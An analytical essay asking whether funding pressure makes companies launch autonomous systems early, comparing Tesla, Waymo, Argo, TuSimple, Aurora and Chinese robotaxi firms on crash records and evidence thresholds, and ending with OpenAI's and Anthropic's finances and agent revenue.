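On July 22, 2026, Tesla told investors that only 380,000 of its 2.5 million paid miles were driven without a monitor in the car. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that the robotaxi service had reached only a handful of cities in Texas and Florida besides Austin, and often covered only their outlying areas. Executives sounded more guarded and talked about the details of expanding in each city. The next day the shares were down 9.8%, which cut Tesla's value by more than $140 billion. Earlier that month,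 Barclays analysts had written that many investors saw the rollout as "somewhat 'slow'".

But Tesla had also just reported poor results. Its operating margin had fallen to 1.4%, and its adjusted earnings were 20 cents a share below forecasts (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). That shortfall was about $700 million, a tiny part of the $140 billion, so investors must have lowered their expectations for later years as well. It is impossible to tell how much of their worry was about robotaxis and how much was about ordinary cars.

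By December, Tesla's market value was about 25% higher than just after the July fall. Tesla had expanded its robotaxi service much faster in the meantime, which fits the idea that investors reward speed, but its car business had also improved.

### Musk's pay award

Musk can earn about 12% of Tesla's shares over ten years under an award that shareholders approved in November 2025. According to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), the award has twelve equal parts, each of which requires Tesla to reach a certain market value and meet a certain number of operational goals. One of the twelve operational goals is a million robotaxis in commercial operation. The others are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, a million robots delivered, and eight profit goals.

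Meridian's summary lists no safety condition. Besides meeting the goals, Musk has to stay at Tesla until the shares vest, and he needs a succession plan to earn the last two parts. A vehicle crash would therefore reduce his award only indirectly, by lowering the share price or making a goal harder to reach.

The first part of Musk's award requires Tesla to reach a market value of $2 trillion, about 19% more than in early December, and to meet any one of the operational goals. At that market value, this part would be worth roughly $10 billion to him, after he gives back the amount the shares were worth when Tesla granted the award.

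The award gives Musk little reason to hurry a particular launch. Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis, which is 0.1% of the robotaxi goal. It could instead reach the delivery goal in about six years by selling cars at its present rate. Robotaxis that run without supervision also count toward that goal, but a thousand of them make almost no difference. Musk has ten years to meet the goals and cannot receive shares for at least seven and a half years. A contract that pays out on a launch this year, like those in the earlier examples, creates much more urgency.

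Tesla's board didn't authorize the award until September 2025, so the award can't explain the first launch that June. But Musk already owned a large stake and was asking for more, so he had other reasons to care about the share price.

### From Austin to the Cybercab

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). NHTSA soon asked about apparent traffic violations. Fortune (2025) quoted Martinez, who tracks Tesla's software from outside the company. His data showed that drivers of privately owned Teslas had to make a critical intervention about every 340 miles. He thought the Austin cars performed similarly, and that Tesla cared more about meeting Musk's June date than about perfecting the technology. Tesla's car sales had fallen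 sharply in the first half of the year. Martinez judged Tesla's priorities as an outsider, so his view is much weaker evidence than an internal message would be.

Tesla started removing the monitors in Austin on January 22, 2026, three weeks after its second deadline. Tesla (2026) told investors that unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla operates under a California permit, the cars still had safety drivers at that point.

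Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that on September 3, Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Because a monitor can't take the wheel as they could in an ordinary car, it is harder for Tesla to bring back full human supervision if the software performs badly. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA gave it until October 30 to reply.

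By early December, Tesla was offering robotaxi rides in eight cities in Texas and Florida. The Cybercab was running in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami on December 10. Musk said Las Vegas and Arizona would be next. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari reports that Tesla didn't explain whether the ten million miles included supervised driving.

### The crash record

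In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, used federal crash reports to count 43 crashes of the company's robotaxis between July 2025 and September 2026. A monitor was in the front seat in 19 of them. Two of those 19 caused injuries, and one sent somebody to the hospital. The other 24 involved cars without monitors, and one of them also led to a reported hospital visit.

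The 24 crashes took place over nearly two million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. The cars without monitors had nine crashes from May to July, by which time they had driven roughly 400,000 miles, and 15 in August and September, over about 1.6 million miles. Their crash rate per mile therefore fell by about half, unless Tesla later adds more September crashes to the record. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage, but these figures suggest they rose more slowly.

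EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reports that Tesla took five months to add a hospitalization to its report on a July 2025 crash. Tesla also blacked out the descriptions of all its early crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo and other developers published theirs. The details had become public by May 2026, according to *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a blog post by BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories. BASENOR found that other drivers had caused many of the first 17 crashes.

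Most of the known crashes seem to have been minor. Fortune (2026) describes one with a truck at 4 miles per hour and two in which a Tesla backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 miles per hour. The cars with monitors had 14 crashes in roughly their first 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek estimates that human drivers have one every 200,000 miles, including unreported crashes. That estimate probably still omits many crashes as small as these, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Tesla. But the comparison also favors Tesla in one way, because the monitors were there to prevent crashes.

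Tesla was at fault in five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the car, according to Motorhead. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox describes a remote employee driving. The Tesla crashes show that its software still needed people to take over and that those people could crash the car, though they don't show that the software itself steered into anything.

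The Cybercab had eight crashes in about two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without knowing its mileage, we can't tell whether it crashes more often than a Model Y. NHTSA is also considering a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. When it opened the case in October, the agency had no reports of related crashes or injuries.

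Tesla's own account is much more favorable. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI said in July there had been "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without monitors, and that Tesla said others had hit its stationary cars. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which covers January 22 to October 18, lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to *特斯拉股东大会* (新浪汽车, 2026).

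The claim of no injuries conflicts with a federal report that Tesla filed. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two passengers reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may have left this out because nobody had confirmed the injury.

### Do the unsupervised miles pass the evidence test?

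There are far too few miles to show anything about deaths, but injuries are common enough for a useful test. The table shows how confident an observer could be that Tesla's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, if the cars had injured nobody over those miles. It uses Kalra and Paddock's formula and their injury rate for human drivers.

| Date in 2026 | Miles without a monitor | Confidence if there were no injuries |
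|---|---|---|
| July 22, with service in six cities | 380,000 | 25% |
| September 3, when Cybercab rides began | 1 million | 54% |
| September 30 | 2 million | 79% |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 91% |

The September 3 mileage comes from James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). The last figure comes from DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written brief on Tesla's safety report. The brief includes California among the places covered, so some of those miles may have been supervised.

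If the Dallas passenger's injury counts, the confidence on October 18 falls from 91% to 69%. The choice of human crash rate matters even more. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about 2.4 injuries over that distance, but Tesla's report gives an expected nine injury crashes. A higher figure makes sense because city streets are more dangerous per mile than highways. If nine were expected, even one injury would be very strong evidence that Tesla's cars were safer. Outside researchers would need to check how Tesla calculated that number.

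The record for all crashes is less encouraging. Tesla's cars had 24 crashes in two million miles, while human drivers would have about eight, including an estimate of unreported ones. Tesla could fairly claim to match human drivers if 16 of its crashes were too minor to count or were entirely someone else's fault.

When Tesla removed the first monitors in January, it had recorded 14 crashes in about 800,000 supervised miles. That record was poor evidence for removing them, though Tesla could see the details of the crashes and may have known that most were harmless. The first unsupervised service was also so small that Tesla needed little direct evidence about deaths before starting it.

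The expansion to five more cities by July is harder to justify. At that point, even a record with no injuries would have given only 25% confidence. Tesla also had data from billions of miles that customers had driven with the software, but those customers were supposed to watch the road and correct its mistakes. By October, Tesla had a much better case for running its small fleet than for running a large one.

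### Did the share price make Tesla hurry?

The argument that Tesla's high share price created the same pressure rests mainly on timing. Musk set public deadlines that supported a very high valuation. Tesla put its first robotaxis on the road in the month he had named, and started removing monitors soon after missing another deadline. It then entered new cities with little evidence from unsupervised driving. Tesla did not need to save on wages when it took these steps.

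However, the expansion was far slower than Musk had promised. A shortage of cars can't explain this, because Tesla makes about 5,000 cars a day, enough to match the whole robotaxi fleet in about five hours. Executives blamed rules that vary between cities, and the software probably wasn't ready for a larger service. Whatever the reason, Tesla endured a year of missed promises and complaints about slowness instead of putting tens of thousands of cars on the road.

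This restraint is real, but the chief executive's promise to serve half the country within months is a poor standard for judging it, because Tesla could fall far short of that promise and still expand faster than its evidence supports. The share price probably influenced Tesla's promises and the dates of its small, visible launches more than the size of its fleet.

Competition and Musk's temperament can explain those dates too. Waymo was far ahead, with more than 200 million autonomous miles by December 2026. Musk is also optimistic about deadlines he doesn't control. In January 2026, he expected European and Chinese regulators to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February. In December, he was still hoping for approval in China and across the European Union.

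Tesla plans a much larger launch in 2027, when it wants customers' own cars to drive without supervision, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). If a million of these cars each drove 10,000 miles a year, they would cover 10 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 110 deaths. If the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, they would cause another 110 deaths a year. So far Musk is moving cautiously with private sales of the Cybercab. He said at the December shareholder meeting that Tesla would sell only "a few" that month, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla employees still have to move stuck cars remotely, and the software that would let owners do it themselves isn't finished.

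## Why did other driverless-vehicle companies wait, slow down or close?

Uber and Cruise are poor tests of whether investors' money leads to early launches, because they are known for their crashes. A company that waited under the same pressure would have attracted much less attention. Other driverless-vehicle companies also had large losses, with very different results. Waymo waited for years and is now growing fast. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI. The trucking company TuSimple hurried, while its competitor Aurora repeatedly postponed its launch. When money ran short or owners lost patience, companies usually shrank or closed their driverless programs rather than launching earlier.

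### Waymo's long wait

Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars in Austin. The project became Waymo in 2016. Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers in the cars, and didn't let the general public ride there without them until October 2020. It began taking passengers onto California's freeways only in November 2025 (Nusca, *What California regulators want from Waymo*, 2026).

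Waymo expanded much more slowly than it had hoped. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars by about 2022. In October 2026 it had roughly 4,000 vehicles of all kinds and aimed to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

Few startups could have survived that delay. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, doesn't publish Waymo's results, but the group of smaller businesses that includes Waymo had an operating loss of more than $4 billion in each of 2023 and 2024. Alphabet can afford this, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control most of the shareholder votes. Understanding AI argued in 2023 that Waymo would not run out of money as long as those two remained committed to it.

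In November 2022 the hedge fund TCI, an outside shareholder in Alphabet, publicly urged the company to cut Waymo's losses drastically. Waymo laid off staff a few months later and shelved its trucking program in the summer of 2023, but it kept expanding its taxi service. Like Uber's investors in 2020, TCI wanted less spending and didn't ask for an earlier launch.

Most of Waymo's losses probably don't come from cheap rides. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, compared with less than $16 on Uber. Waymo wasn't using low fares to take passengers from Uber, though $20 may not cover the cost of the ride.

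### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer with injuries to pedestrians.

Waymo's own researchers make these comparisons. An earlier version, peer-reviewed and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Outsiders can check the number of Waymo crashes because the company must report them to federal regulators. The human crash rate is easier to dispute, since it depends on which roads and drivers the researchers choose. But a different choice probably wouldn't eliminate a gap this large, so Waymo passes the harm test for injuries.

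The evidence about deaths is still thin. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a record with no deaths, but its cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then struck him. Human drivers would have caused about 2.9 deaths over 270 million miles, and the difference between two and 2.9 means very little. Waymo's software didn't cause either crash, but leaving them out would be unfair unless the human figure also left out crashes that somebody else caused.

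### Closed lanes, police and school buses

In 2026 Waymo's vehicles endangered construction workers, interfered at emergency scenes and broke traffic laws, which are among the risks that a good average safety record can hide.

In May Waymo stopped its freeway rides after cars entered construction zones. Some had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles (Dent, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, 2026). A recall like this usually means a software update and a federal filing rather than a return to the factory. Waymo began restoring freeway rides in late July.

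At least eight more such incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, according to Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Waymo updated the software again on November 6, and Wilkins reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. However, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars to November 5, the day before the update, so it is unclear whether the update had already failed when California acted.

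On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." Besides the construction zones, the DMV cited a car that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one over closed freeway lanes and the other because the cars didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

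Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every five days. If the problem persisted at the same rate per car, a fleet of 20,000 would have about one a day. Road crews would be in the most danger, and they have no say in whether Waymo launches.

Waymo's software fix for how its cars respond to school buses may also have failed. The cars had passed stopped buses whose red lights were flashing, and the company had updated its whole fleet by November 17, 2025. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. The recall filing mentions no collisions.

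These cases show a weakness in how Waymo checks its repairs. Waymo drove most of its 270 million miles on ordinary streets with earlier software, so those miles are weak evidence of whether a new version will recognize a line of cones at 65 miles per hour. Waymo has good evidence for its street service, but its return to the freeways in July probably fails the evidence test, although the company may have had test results that looked convincing at the time.

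### Has outside money made Waymo hurry?

Alphabet alone funded Waymo until 2020. Waymo has since raised about $27 billion from Alphabet and others, according to the car site evmagz, including $16 billion in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cites an earlier report that Alphabet would provide $13 billion of the $16 billion. If so, outside investors paid about $3 billion for 2.4% of a company valued at $126 billion, far too small a stake to outvote Alphabet.

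Waymo's investors paid a high price. At half a million rides a week and $20 a ride, Waymo takes in about $520 million a year, so they valued it at roughly 240 times its annual fares. They can make money only if the company becomes many times larger.

In October Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. The interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026). Those 5.25 points alone cost about $260 million a year, or $10 for every ride Waymo now provides. With five times as many rides, the cost per ride would fall to $2. The loan therefore gives Waymo a reason to grow quickly, though Alphabet could easily help with the payments.

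Waymo sped up after raising the money. Its February announcement, *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), promised expansion with "unprecedented velocity". Waymo served six metropolitan areas at the time and 15 by September. On October 19, while Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes, Dimauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) that the company would spend part of the loan on reaching 20,000 vehicles.

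Waymo expanded faster when it had plenty of money, so ambition or competition explains its pace better than a struggle to survive. Competition is only a partial fit, because Waymo more than tripled its annual rides in 2025, just after its main rival, Cruise, had closed. Tesla entered the market that June, but Waymo's growth was already under way. Perhaps the cars had become good enough for Waymo to sell rides widely.

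Waymo is also more cautious than its announcements suggest. California's order didn't apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides there too. It had planned to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. Its fleet grew by fewer than 700 between the June and November recalls, so to reach that number it would have to add about 3,500 in the last six weeks of the year. Cruise aimed to be in ten cities by the end of 2023, according to Parker and colleagues, though it had driven only a few million miles without a driver.

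Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways three months before the February investment, so the investment can't explain that decision. Outside money has probably made Waymo enter new cities sooner, and it may have made a long absence from the freeways harder to accept. But there is no public evidence that an investor asked Waymo to return to the freeways in July.

### Argo AI closes before it launches

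In 2017, Ford announced a $1 billion investment in Argo AI, a Pittsburgh startup. Volkswagen joined in 2020 with a deal worth $2.6 billion. Ford wanted a driverless service by 2021 but later postponed it to 2022.

In May 2022 Argo took the safety drivers out of some cars in Miami and Austin, but only its own employees could ride in them. Cars that the public booked through Lyft still had safety drivers. In October Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself.

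Argo had looked for new investors and found none. A company in that position has a strong reason to open a driverless service to the public, because doing so would impress investors. Argo's employee rides may have been partly meant to impress them, but it never opened the rides to the public. In Boyle and Guthrie's model, only a mild shortage of money hastens an investment. Argo seems to have gone from well funded to closed with little time in between, because two owners supplied nearly all its money and both stopped at the same time.

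### TuSimple hurries and Aurora postpones

TuSimple raised more than $1 billion when it listed its shares in April 2021, and it promised to run a truck with nobody on board by the end of the year. On December 22, one of its trucks drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night with an empty cab.

In April 2022 another TuSimple truck, this one with a safety driver and an engineer on board, swerved across a highway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. The computer had carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed the people in the cab for turning the system on before it was ready. Researchers told the Wall Street Journal that the software should never have carried out such an old command, no matter who turned it on. More than a dozen former employees were among those who told the paper that the company was risking safety in its rush to market.

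TuSimple's hurry is the best documented among these companies, but it had enough cash for at least three years when the truck crashed. The pressure came from a public deadline and a share price that depended on it, much as at Tesla. Poor management may explain as much as that pressure does. TuSimple's board dismissed its chief executive in October 2022 over his dealings with another trucking company, and the company began closing its US business in late 2023.

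Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit, was much more worried about money. In a September 2022 memo that became public, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, listed options that included job cuts and a sale to Apple or Microsoft. Aurora nevertheless moved its planned launch from late 2023 to 2024. It raised $820 million in 2023 and nearly $500 million in August 2024. That October, it delayed the launch again, to April 2025, because it hadn't finished checking the system.

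Aurora missed two deadlines, and its shareholders tolerated the delays. Such delays would be expected if money lets a company wait. But the software may also have been unready however much money Aurora had, in which case the company had no choice.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but said the observer wasn't needed for safety and wouldn't drive. PACCAR would have shared the blame for a crash but had much less to gain from an early launch.

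By January 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven about 250,000 miles under these arrangements, without a crash that the company blamed on its system. Even with no crashes at all, that distance would give only 38% confidence that the trucks crash no more often than human drivers. At that time, Aurora planned to remove the observers again in the second quarter of 2026, using trucks from another manufacturer, International.

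### One supervisor for thirty cars in China

Baidu, the Chinese search company, pays for its robotaxis partly with money from its other businesses, as Alphabet does. Pony.ai and WeRide depend on the stock market, and both listed in New York in 2024 and in Hong Kong a year later. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue grew nearly sevenfold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but both companies were still losing money, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (2026).

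Pony.ai says that its newest cars break even in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. In Shenzhen each car made 23 trips and brought in 338 yuan (a little under $50) a day. Breaking even means that a car's fares cover its own costs, such as charging, cleaning, insurance and remote staff. Those costs don't include research and expansion, so Pony.ai can break even on each car and still lose money as a company.

Remote staff are one of the costs Pony.ai can still cut. When its Guangzhou cars broke even in late 2025, one remote assistant looked after about 20 of them. The company told Huxiu that its technology now allows 30, though assistants may not be handling that many yet.

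If staffing one assistant's desk around the clock costs 1,000 yuan a day, each car's share is 50 yuan with 20 cars per desk and 33 yuan with 30. The saving of 17 yuan is only 5% of a car's revenue, but it would be nearly all the profit of a car that otherwise barely breaks even.

The evidence that Pony.ai gave Huxiu is about costs. Judging whether 30 cars are safe would require knowing how often they ask for help, how long they wait and what happens in the meantime. If each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 1.7% of the time in a group of 20 and 3.6% in a group of 30. Such overlaps might be acceptable if a waiting car is safely parked, but not if it has stopped on a highway.

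But one problem can stop many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at the same time that some sat blocking intersections. On March 31, 2026, around a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan because of what the police called a system failure. An average ratio of remote staff to cars that seems ample on an ordinary day can be far too low during an event like this.

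Some evidence supports thin supervision. Waymo disclosed in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and its injury record is very good. But that ratio is safe for Pony.ai only if its software is as good as Waymo's, and nobody has published a comparable study of the Chinese fleets. Neolix, which runs about 27,000 driverless delivery vehicles in China, has one person for every 50. Its vehicles carry parcels, so an abandoned one is less urgent. Even so, its chief executive told Huxiu that once a city has more than a thousand vehicles running around the clock, it has safety problems that a smaller fleet never encountered.

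### Permits and partners

Regulators often changed where companies launched. California did not allow heavy driverless trucks when TuSimple and Aurora were getting started, so they went to Arizona and Texas. In 2021 California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign. Pony.ai still had its Chinese business, where it needs new approvals in each city. Local officials there also consider how robotaxis would affect taxi drivers' jobs, so a slow rollout in China doesn't necessarily reflect caution about safety.

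Regulators need good information to use permits well. In 2023, San Francisco officials asked Cruise and Waymo for data on stalled and erratic cars. Both companies gave vague answers, according to Parker and colleagues, but the state still let them charge for rides at all hours. California could act faster in November 2026 because its DMV had already restricted Waymo once that year and knew that the promised corrections hadn't worked.

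Business partners can be stricter than regulators, as PACCAR was with Aurora. They can also end a program for reasons unrelated to safety, as Ford and Volkswagen did.

### Ten companies compared

The runway in this table is the one at the time of the main launch decision, where that is known.

| Company | Main funder | Runway | Deadline or target | Launch decision | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
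| Waymo | Alphabet, with some outside investors | Years | 20,000 cars by end of 2027 | Removed drivers slowly; expanded fast in 2026 | Far fewer injuries than human drivers; repeated freeway and school-bus failures |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | Until its owners stopped paying | Ford's 2021 service, later 2022 | Driverless rides for employees only | No major crash blamed on its cars |
| TuSimple | Stock market | At least three years | Empty truck by end of 2021 | Met the deadline by nine days | Barrier crash in 2022 |
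| Aurora | Stock market | Uncertain in 2022, longer after new funding | Late 2023, then 2024, then April 2025 | Postponed; observer returned within weeks | No crash blamed on its system by January 2026; few miles |
| Pony.ai | Stock market | Several years after its listings | More than 3,000 cars by end of 2026 | Driverless service in large Chinese cities | Lost a California permit in 2021; little public data |
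| WeRide | Stock market | Several years after its listings | Large fleets abroad by 2030 | Driverless service in China and Abu Dhabi | Little public data |
| Baidu | Its own businesses | Years | Break even in Wuhan by end of 2024 | Driverless service in Wuhan from 2022 | Mass stoppage in 2026; little public data |
| Uber | Private investors | Unit feared closure | Driverless taxis by end of 2018 | One operator per test car instead of two | Pedestrian killed in 2018 |
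| Cruise | GM, earlier also SoftBank | As long as GM kept paying | SoftBank milestone; $1 billion revenue in 2025 | Public launch in 2022, rapid expansion in 2023 | Pedestrian dragged in 2023 |
| Tesla | Its own revenue and shareholders | About ten years | Musk's public dates | Small launches near those dates | Mostly minor crashes; few unsupervised miles |

TuSimple and Tesla hurried despite having plenty of cash, while Argo and Aurora held back despite serious money worries. Financial need is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a hurried launch. Ten cases are enough to show this, but not to show whether financial need makes a hurried launch more likely, or by how much.

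Deadlines look like a more promising explanation. Uber, Cruise, TuSimple and Tesla all took steps that their evidence didn't support, and all four had a promised date or a funding milestone for going driverless. Of the other companies, only Argo and Aurora had one. If deadlines made no difference, all four would fall within that group of six by chance about 7% of the time. But it is easy to choose a group that fits after seeing who hurried. Adding Waymo, which also had ambitious plans in 2018, raises the figure to 17%.

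The companies also influenced one another. Uber's crash made its competitors more careful, and Cruise's made regulators quicker to suspend a service. Aurora and Waymo knew about both crashes when they made their later decisions, so the crashes may explain their caution as much as their investors' patience does.

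## Are AI companies releasing autonomous agents early to cover their losses?

OpenAI and Anthropic have released AI agents with known faults, but there is little evidence that they did so to cover losses. Anthropic's sales now nearly cover its costs. OpenAI loses far more, yet in September 2026 it shelved a model that fell short in its safety tests. Both companies do have a financial reason to hurry, but it is mainly that they need customers to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power they have promised to buy.

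### What the two companies earn and spend

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic had to publish its figures before it listed its shares in November 2026, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them. The two companies' figures cover different periods, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison.

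| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $20.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Net loss | $60.4 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Operating loss per $1 of revenue | $1.60 | $0.04 |

Anthropic's net loss is mostly an accounting entry. The company had issued convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the $72.4 billion increase as a loss. That loss took no cash out of the company, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in those six months.

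Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). In the last quarter of that year, it took in about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), but by the second quarter of 2026, it took in more than $2. Its adjusted operating margin was 19% in that quarter and 11% in the next, when revenue reached $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The adjusted figures leave out some costs, including the shares Anthropic gives its employees.

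Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. It has therefore used up about $10 billion of its investors' money, somewhat less than Uber lost between 2014 and 2018.

Anthropic's promises to its suppliers are much larger. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Other totals range from $518 billion in a September draft of the prospectus (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*) to Mowshowitz's $800 billion, probably because they include different agreements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing costs by 2030.

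If Anthropic has to pay the $441 billion in equal parts over seven years, it would pay $63 billion a year, nearly three times the rate at which it was spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the extra cost would use up its $131 billion in roughly four years. Money from its stock-market offering, which the Associated Press put at about $81 billion, would extend that period.

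Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. Its customers, however, can leave quickly. A rational manager ignores money already lost but has to plan for payments due next year. So if financial pressure is speeding up Anthropic's launches, these contracts are a more likely reason than its past losses.

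### Do customers pay less than their agents cost to run?

An AI company buys computing power to train its models and then to serve them, which means running the finished model each time a customer gives it work. Only the cost of serving rises with each sale, so it is the cost to compare with the price.

Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Even if all of that computing had gone to serving customers, they would have paid on average about twice what it cost. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. That probably exceeded OpenAI's revenue for the year, but some of the money paid for training, so OpenAI may still have charged its customers more than it cost to serve them.

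Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a 2025 interview how a company can lose money on profitable products. Suppose, leaving out the cost of serving, that a model costs $100 million to train one year and brings in $200 million the next. If the company spends $1 billion on training a successor in that second year, it reports a loss of $800 million, although the first model brought in twice what it cost to train. The company could end the loss by training a cheaper successor, without launching anything early, but it doesn't do this because customers might move to a rival's better model. The loss is therefore largely a result of competition.

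Averages can hide customers who cost far more than they pay. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than he had expected. That July, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. The company said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model, at least a hundred times the fee.

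Developers do sell these flat-fee monthly plans at a loss, at least to the heaviest users. But the plans give them a reason to restrain their agents, because an agent that works unsupervised all night adds to the loss. Anthropic responded by rationing this kind of use. The incentive reverses when customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. The developer then earns nothing while an agent waits for permission, so greater autonomy brings in more money. A company with no past losses would have the same incentive.

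### Agents, advertising and falling costs

Agents are an important source of revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies expect more from them. Claude Code's annualized revenue was $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investor site inter.capital. The February figure was about 18% of Anthropic's revenue at the time. The total share from agents must be higher, because many customers build their own agents and pay Anthropic to use its models. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced agents and expected agents to provide 20–25% of its revenue in the long run.

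Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core plan is more ambitious. He reads the prospectus as a plan to use each AI model to help build a better one, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, Anthropic's most important agents are the ones it uses itself, and the fear of losing to rivals is different from the fear of not recovering past losses.

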